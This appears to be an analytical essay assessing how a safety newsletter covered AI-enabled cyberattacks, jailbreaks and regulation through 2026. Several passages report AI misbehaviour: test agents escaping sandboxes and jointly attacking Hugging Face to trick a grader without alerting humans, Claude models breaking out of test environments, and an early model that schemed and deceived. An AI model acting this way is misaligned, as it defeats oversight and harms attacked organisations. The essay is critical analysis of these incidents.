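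In August 2026, CAIS reported SecureBio's assessment of the risk of catastrophe from chemical and biological weapons made with substantial help from Claude Opus 4.6. SecureBio, which had helped to build the VCT, called the risk "very low but not negligible" for known weapons, and low but with substantial uncertainty for new ones. This assessment is a better guide to the danger than a test score. CAIS had led issue 52 with the VCT, but it gave SecureBio's assessment one line near the end of the Center for AI Safety's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* (issue 78).

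### Hackers and their assistants

On cyberattacks, the newsletter has reported how real attackers use AI. The Center for AI Safety's *Reasoning Models* (issue 47, February 2025) covered Google's discovery that government-backed hackers from more than 20 countries were using its Gemini models. The hackers used Gemini mainly as a research assistant, and they failed to get round its safeguards with publicly available jailbreaks. CAIS judged that AI had made existing hackers more productive but hadn't revolutionised cyber warfare. Google described similar uses in late 2025, including technical research and writing phishing messages.

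Google could catch only hackers who used its own service, and CAIS warned that nobody could track the misuse of open-weight models such as DeepSeek-R1. CAIS's *AI Is Assisting Cyberattacks* (issue 80, September 2026) later supported this worry, reporting that state-sponsored Chinese hackers using AI could launch more than twice as many attacks as before. According to Taiwanese researchers, the hackers mostly used DeepSeek, which was cheap and had relatively weak guardrails.

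In issue 66, the Center for AI Safety reported in one line that "cybercriminals" had used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to automate 80% to 90% of the tasks in real attacks. The word "cybercriminals" is misleading, because Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a spying campaign that Anthropic blamed on a Chinese state-sponsored group. States already have skilled hackers, so the case is better evidence that AI saves experts' labour than that it turns amateurs into hackers. The percentage can also mislead, because the tasks left to humans included some of the most important decisions. According to Anthropic, humans chose the targets and reviewed the work at various points.

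### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 but gave it only to selected organisations, to find and fix flaws in their software. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) gave the model one sentence in *Cyberattacks & Datacenter Moratorium Bill* (issue 71), in a story about attacks on the AI industry's software, and linked to the access programme, Project Glasswing. CAIS wrote that Mythos had found critical vulnerabilities in every major operating system and browser, without attributing the claim to Anthropic. *AI Safety Enters the Political Mainstream & Musk Loses OpenAI Lawsuit* (issue 73) later credited Mythos and GPT-5.5 with making AI cybersecurity more visible in Washington.

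Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that its roughly 50 initial partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. This count raises the same question as the MIT exercise, because the partners might have found many of the flaws with older tools if they had searched as hard.

### The attack on Hugging Face

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, disclosed a cyberattack that turned out to be the work of AI agents. Five days later, according to the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, OpenAI said that the agents were its own and that it had been testing their hacking skills. They ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model. CAIS led issue 78 of its newsletter with the attack and also reported that Claude models had broken into three organisations from supposedly sealed test environments.

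CAIS's first account wasn't quite right. It wrote that the models' guardrails "had been removed", while the SANS Institute described them as reduced. It also wrote that the models hacked Hugging Face to steal the answers to a test. *OpenAI Agents' Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) then gave new details of how the agents had worked together. In issue 80, after OpenAI and outside researchers had published full reports, CAIS wrote that the agents attacked to find information about the automatic grading system so that they could trick it, without pointing out that this differed from its earlier explanation. About 700 of the roughly 1,200 agents joined the attack, and none alerted a human.

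CAIS presented the attack as a demonstration of misalignment. Ortutay (2026) reported in *A timeline of developments in AI safety* that some critics instead blame such incidents on poor security at AI companies. Both explanations seem right. Weak security explains how the agents got out, but not why hundreds of them joined an attack that nobody had asked for. Anthropic blamed both security and alignment failures for its incidents. The attack is weaker evidence about misuse, because ordinary customers don't get models with their guardrails lowered for testing.

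### Power plants, water systems and "Black October"

The evidence that AI was helping people attack infrastructure was mixed. In issue 80, CAIS reported that the US cybersecurity agency had warned of hackers using AI-generated code against equipment common in water, energy and chemical plants. CAIS also described attacks on more than 100 US water facilities and an attack that shut a UK power plant for four days, but cited no direct evidence that AI played a part in either case. It linked the UK attack to those in the US agency's warning by citing experts who thought it reasonably likely that one Iran-backed group was behind them all.

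CAIS also claimed in bold that AI currently helps attackers more than defenders, arguing that hackers can choose among countless flaws while defenders have to fix them all. This is plausible, but CAIS gave no measurements to support it, and the flaws found through Project Glasswing are evidence that defenders benefit a great deal too.

In issue 84, on 27 October, Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) reported in *AI-Driven Cybersecurity Issues Heighten Fears of “Hackpocalypse”* that some experts were calling the month "Black October". A few days earlier, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) had judged in *The cyberpocalypse is here — sort of* that the threat was real but looked different from what people might have imagined. That week's emergency involved flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs a large share of the world's websites. Security researchers had found the flaws with AI's help and reported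 them, and some sites restricted access while installing the fixes.

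## How does it get from capability news to arguments for regulation?

The newsletter's stories about new models often end in a claim about policy. To support that claim, CAIS needs a further premise about how AI companies or governments behave, because a dangerous model doesn't justify a law if we can trust its developer to handle it. CAIS usually has good evidence that models are becoming more capable, but its evidence for the further premise varies a lot.

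### Competition and caution

The earliest of these arguments, in Issue 1's story on ChatGPT plugins, is that the people running AI companies believe the technology is very dangerous, but competition leads them to release things they would otherwise hold back. As direct evidence that they believe this, the Center for AI Safety quoted OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who said that the bad case was "lights out for all of us", and Anthropic, which had warned that competitive races might lead companies to deploy untrustworthy systems. Its only evidence that competition had led to such releases was the timing of OpenAI's and Anthropic's launches, and it had no statement from Anthropic explaining why it launched when it did.

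Anthropic itself provided better evidence three years later. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75* covered a June 2026 essay in which Anthropic wrote that the world would benefit from having the option to slow or pause frontier development, though it didn't say that it wanted to pause immediately. It indicated that it wouldn't pause alone, because that would let the "least cautious" developers catch up. Anthropic was saying that its rivals' behaviour would affect whether it could pause, which is most of what CAIS had claimed in issue 1.

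The best reply is that there is a race, and if someone will build these systems anyway, it may be better for the most responsible company to lead than to drop out. *AISN #85* covered this dispute among safety advocates (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). The reply depends on knowing which company is the most responsible, and on that company staying responsible under pressure from the others. Anyone who doubts either will want a slowdown that binds every company, which probably requires governments.

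The Center for AI Safety hasn't always considered competition so powerful. In July 2023, its *Leading AI Companies Join White House's Voluntary Commitment to Enhance AI Safety* praised seven companies for showing that corporations could improve oversight "while remaining competitive".

### Promises that companies can rewrite

The seven companies had promised the White House that they would test their models for dangerous capabilities and share information about safety risks. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #16* noted that these promises were non-binding and covered only future models more powerful than existing ones. CAIS strongly supported the commitments and hoped that binding ones would follow.

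In issue 47 (February 2025), the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) reported that OpenAI had released Deep Research without a system card. OpenAI had pledged to publish a report with safety evaluations for every significant new model it released to the public. Deep Research gave the public its first access to the full o3 model, so CAIS wrote that the release "appears to violate" the pledge.

OpenAI did publish a system card on 25 February, about three weeks after the launch. This weakens the charge, since the pledge as CAIS quoted it sets no deadline. OpenAI could also have argued that a release limited to subscribers paying $200 a month was barely public. Neither defence is very good, because anyone with $200 could use the model for three weeks before outsiders learned how it had done on tests of dangerous skills, and such reports are much less useful when late.

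The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #56* (2025) made the full argument against voluntary governance, using Claude Opus 4 as its example. CAIS described two changes to Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, in which the company sets out the protections it will apply as its models become more dangerous:

- In September 2023, Anthropic promised to define "warning sign evaluations" for the next level of danger, ASL-4, before any of its models reached ASL-3. It removed the requirement in October 2024, and it hadn't defined the evaluations when it released Opus 4 in May 2025.
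- Shortly before it announced ASL-3 protections for Opus 4, Anthropic narrowed the security that they required. The protections no longer had to stop employees from stealing the model's weights (its trained parameters) if those employees already had access to "systems that process model weights".

CAIS didn't report Anthropic's reasons for either change, and wrote that its conclusion held whether or not the changes were justified. But the reasons matter, because a company might drop a deadline that turned out to be unworkable, or it might drop one because a rival was about to launch a model. Only the rival's launch would support CAIS's warning about "competitive pressure to rush releases". The first change came seven months before the release, so it seems less likely to have been a last-minute concession, but the second change looks more suspicious.

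CAIS concluded that voluntary commitments are "not sufficient to ensure" safe releases, which follows from the fact that companies can rewrite them. It also made the stronger claim that voluntary governance is "not to be relied on". Two edits by one company are little evidence for that, and the same release includes a counterexample: Anthropic applied its ASL-3 protections without having established that Opus 4 needed them. A researcher then got past the model's safeguards and obtained more than 15 pages of instructions for making sarin, a nerve agent, which shows that the protections were weak, not that the company had abandoned them.

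Another part of the story better supported CAIS's stronger conclusion. Apollo Research had found that an early version of Opus 4 schemed and deceived, and had advised Anthropic not to release it. Anthropic said it had fixed the problem, but CAIS saw no sign that Apollo had tested the final version. Anthropic was free to decide for itself that the fix was good enough.

Governments can also rewrite laws, but a legislature normally has to do so in public, and a company that breaks the law in the meantime may face a penalty.

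### Chips for China

In Issue 47, CAIS also argued for export controls, the US limits on selling advanced AI chips abroad. It disputed one explanation for the fall in Nvidia's share price after DeepSeek-R1 came out, that computing power had become less important because DeepSeek had built a frontier model with a fraction of what US companies had. CAIS argued that turning V3 into R1 had been cheap because OpenAI had already shown with o1 that the method worked. It expected that better reasoning models would still need more reinforcement learning and longer reasoning, and that companies would want to run many copies at once.

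CAIS therefore concluded that US companies with more chips could build better models and deploy them more widely, and that export controls remained important. According to a RAND commentary it cited, the US should be glad that DeepSeek had trained V3 on 2,000 of Nvidia's H800 chips and not on 200,000 of Nvidia's latest chips.

It also conceded that China would have very capable models anyway, and that any safety strategy would have to allow for this. This exposes a gap in the argument, because CAIS gave good reasons to think that chips bring a technical and economic lead, but not that the lead makes anyone safer. US companies could use the lead to take more care or to go faster, and CAIS's own argument about competition suggests they would go faster.

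In issue 77, the Center for AI Safety summarised a scenario project called AI 2040. In one of the project's plans, the US sabotages Chinese AI development and uses its lead to work on safety. Its forecasters prefer another plan, in which the two countries agree to stop training new frontier models until each can check what the other is doing.

Another objection is that restricting access to a technology encourages people to find alternatives. After the US government blocked foreign access to one of Anthropic's models in June 2026, *Open Platforms Beat Power Plays*, a letter published by the education company DeepLearning.AI, argued that the restrictions were speeding up efforts by businesses and countries to secure AI that no one else could switch off. Transformer's *Is Fable the wakeup call DC needed?* noted reports that the restrictions had created an opportunity for Mistral, which offers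 open-weight models. The same reasoning applies to chips, since a country that can't buy the best ones has a strong reason to make its own.

Later events fit both views of export controls. In July 2026, CAIS reported that the Chinese company Moonshot AI was closing the gap with the best US models but generally not matching them. Supporters can say that a shortage of chips kept China behind, and critics can say that China wasn't far behind. The policy also changed, which makes its effect harder to judge. *AI Safety Newsletter #67* had reported that Nvidia had won approval to sell its high-end H200 chips to China. By July 2026, the Senate's annual defence bill included measures to write chip restrictions into law and to give allies that make chipmaking equipment 150 days to match them.

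### Required testing in California

CAIS argues that models may soon be able to help cause a catastrophe, and that companies under pressure from rivals may not test for this or act on what they find, so the law should require them to do both. SB 1047, the California bill that CAIS's advocacy arm co-sponsored, would have required developers to test frontier models for hazardous capabilities and take steps against catastrophic risks.

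In issue 42, the Center for AI Safety reported Governor Gavin Newsom's veto of SB 1047 alongside the release of o1. It didn't connect the two stories, but they are related. OpenAI had rated o1-preview and o1-mini "medium" for risk, which was too low to trigger the safety procedures it had committed to, and CAIS thought that "high" might not be far off. Without a law like SB 1047, it would mostly be up to OpenAI what to do if a model reached that level.

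Newsom objected that the bill singled out the largest and most expensive models, regardless of whether they were used to make critical decisions, handle sensitive data or operate in high-risk settings. He said it might therefore give the public "a false sense of security".

There is a good answer to Newsom's objection. A model that can help someone plan a biological attack is dangerous even in an ordinary chat window, and a law against catastrophes doesn't have to cover every harm that a small model might do in a hospital or a bank. But there is a better objection, based on o1. If a model gets better by thinking for longer, the computing power used to train it becomes a poorer guide to what it can do. A law that uses training compute to decide which models to test could then miss some dangerous ones.

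Friedland (2024), writing for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, reported that observers also attributed the veto to lobbying by technology and venture capital firms and to opposition from prominent Californian members of Congress. CAIS hinted at the same thing when it noted that major donors to Newsom with financial interests in AI companies had celebrated. According to Friedland, Anthropic and Elon Musk supported the bill after amendments, while OpenAI thought regulation should be left to the federal government. CAIS didn't mention this division in the industry, although Anthropic's support would have helped its case.

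The bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, tried again and succeeded in 2025 with SB 53, which Transformer's *The AI midterms have already begun* called a "big comeback". SB 53 requires developers to publish transparency reports when they release new frontier models. In issue 77, CAIS reported the Midas Project's argument that SpaceXAI may have broken this law by releasing Grok 4.5 without such reports. CAIS gave this one sentence and included no response from the company, so it is best treated as an allegation.

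Still, OpenAI faced criticism in 2025 over a missing report for Deep Research, whereas SpaceXAI might face a fine. The possibility of a fine is an advantage of binding rules, provided the state enforces them.

### The government takes a model offline

In June 2026 the US government went much further than SB 1047 would have, without a new law. It had already asked Anthropic not to give more organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, according to Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun*. At the start of June, President Trump signed an executive order asking companies to show new models to the government 30 days before general release.

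On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, which it described as similar in capability to Mythos but with safeguards. Three days later, the government ordered it to cut off all foreign nationals, including those on its own staff. Anthropic couldn't separate citizens from other users, so it suspended access for everyone.

The order came after Amazon researchers got Fable to reveal flaws in some software. According to Transformer, government testers had examined the model before its release and hadn't told Anthropic to hold it back. An independent security expert thought Amazon's findings weren't very concerning. But Amazon's chief executive raised them with officials, who reportedly gave Anthropic 90 minutes to withdraw the model and imposed export controls when it resisted.

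In issue 75, CAIS reported Anthropic's defence that developers probably can't yet make a model fully resistant to jailbreaks, and that Fable's safeguards were better than any before them. CAIS replied that Anthropic itself had judged Mythos 5, the version without those safeguards, too risky for public release. CAIS argued that if users could easily get round the safeguards, Fable might pose a risk that would justify intervention in any other technology.

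This is a strong reply, but it depends on its condition being true. In the same statement of 12 June, Anthropic had called the jailbreak "narrow" and said that it gave attackers no more help than other public models did. That claim bears directly on CAIS's argument, yet CAIS left it out of issue 75 and included it only in *AISN #76*, nearly three weeks later, when Fable was already back. *The Weekly Inference*, a column by the law firm Steptoe, described a jailbreak that got the model to identify security flaws in code and, in one case, show how to exploit one.

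The government lifted the order on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day. According to Steptoe, Anthropic had agreed to look for security weaknesses in its models, coordinate future launches with the government and report malicious use. The Commerce Department's AI centre had also tested a new safety filter.

By then OpenAI was going through a less strict version of the same process. It delayed the wider release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, offering the model to a small group of trusted partners on 26 June and releasing it to the public on 9 July. OpenAI said this kind of government access process shouldn't become the "long-term default". Both companies wanted a consistent procedure for future releases.

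The government tested Fable before its release, but this didn't prevent the dispute, apparently because nobody had agreed how serious a jailbreak had to be to block a model. Testing worked better for GPT-5.6. The UK's AI Security Institute found jailbreaks for the model's hacking abilities "within hours", and OpenAI says it dealt with them before the public release. A law that requires tests but doesn't say what counts as failing could produce more disputes like the one over Fable.

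Security experts led by Alex Stamos, formerly of Meta, also objected that withdrawing Fable hurt the people defending computer systems more than it hurt attackers. Transformer reported this objection, but CAIS didn't mention it in issue 76.

CAIS recommended very little in issues 75 to 77. It mostly reported events and predicted more of them, writing that interventions would "likely become more frequent" and that government involvement would be "the norm". It made a considerable leap when it suggested that a government willing to block models with hacking skills could also prohibit companies from fully automating AI development. The government had used an export control, which restricts foreigners' access to a product. Controlling research inside a US company would probably require different powers, and the Fable case is little evidence of whether any administration would seek them.

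### The accord and the midterms

The government soon returned to voluntary agreements. In August, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reported that leading AI companies had agreed to a framework for government review of frontier models. The framework gave companies a common procedure, as Anthropic and OpenAI had wanted, but the White House didn't publish it, so outsiders couldn't check whether it was any good.

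On 29 September, six companies signed a public document, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. In *AISN #83*, Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) explained that "super intelligence" was Trump's preferred name for AI, and their introduction described the commitments as voluntary. Four of the signatories, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, had also made the White House commitments of 2023.

The accord is more specific about oversight within companies than CAIS's summary of the 2023 promises. According to Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, the companies agreed to set up internal controls, have an independent auditor assess them, and create board committees to review the results. Trump called the accord "morally binding". According to its text, turning the steps into law over time may make sense, which is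 roughly what CAIS had hoped would follow from the 2023 promises. Until that happens, a company can still walk away, so the objection from issue 56 also applies to the accord.

Whether Congress acts depends partly on voters. Issue 1 cited a poll in which 55% of Americans supported a federal agency for AI. In issue 85, Hiscott and Hendrycks looked for similar support in the midterm elections of November 2026. Their headline was that the results favoured candidates who backed AI regulation. They reported, for example, that Tomorrow Together, a campaign group that supports such candidates, had won all six races in which it spent money.

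Six wins out of six is weaker evidence than it sounds, because campaign groups choose their races and Democrats did so well that many of their candidates would have won without help. Alex Bores, who wrote New York's RAISE Act on AI, had lost a Democratic primary in June in which groups on both sides of the AI debate spent heavily. Hiscott and Hendrycks were more careful in the text, stating in bold that AI's effect on the congressional results was unclear. In one poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote, but more said the same of issues such as corruption and the cost of living.

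Hashim (2026) reached a similar judgement in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*. AI didn't seem to have decided people's votes, except in some local races and ballot measures. But he thought the new Congress made strong AI legislation much more likely.
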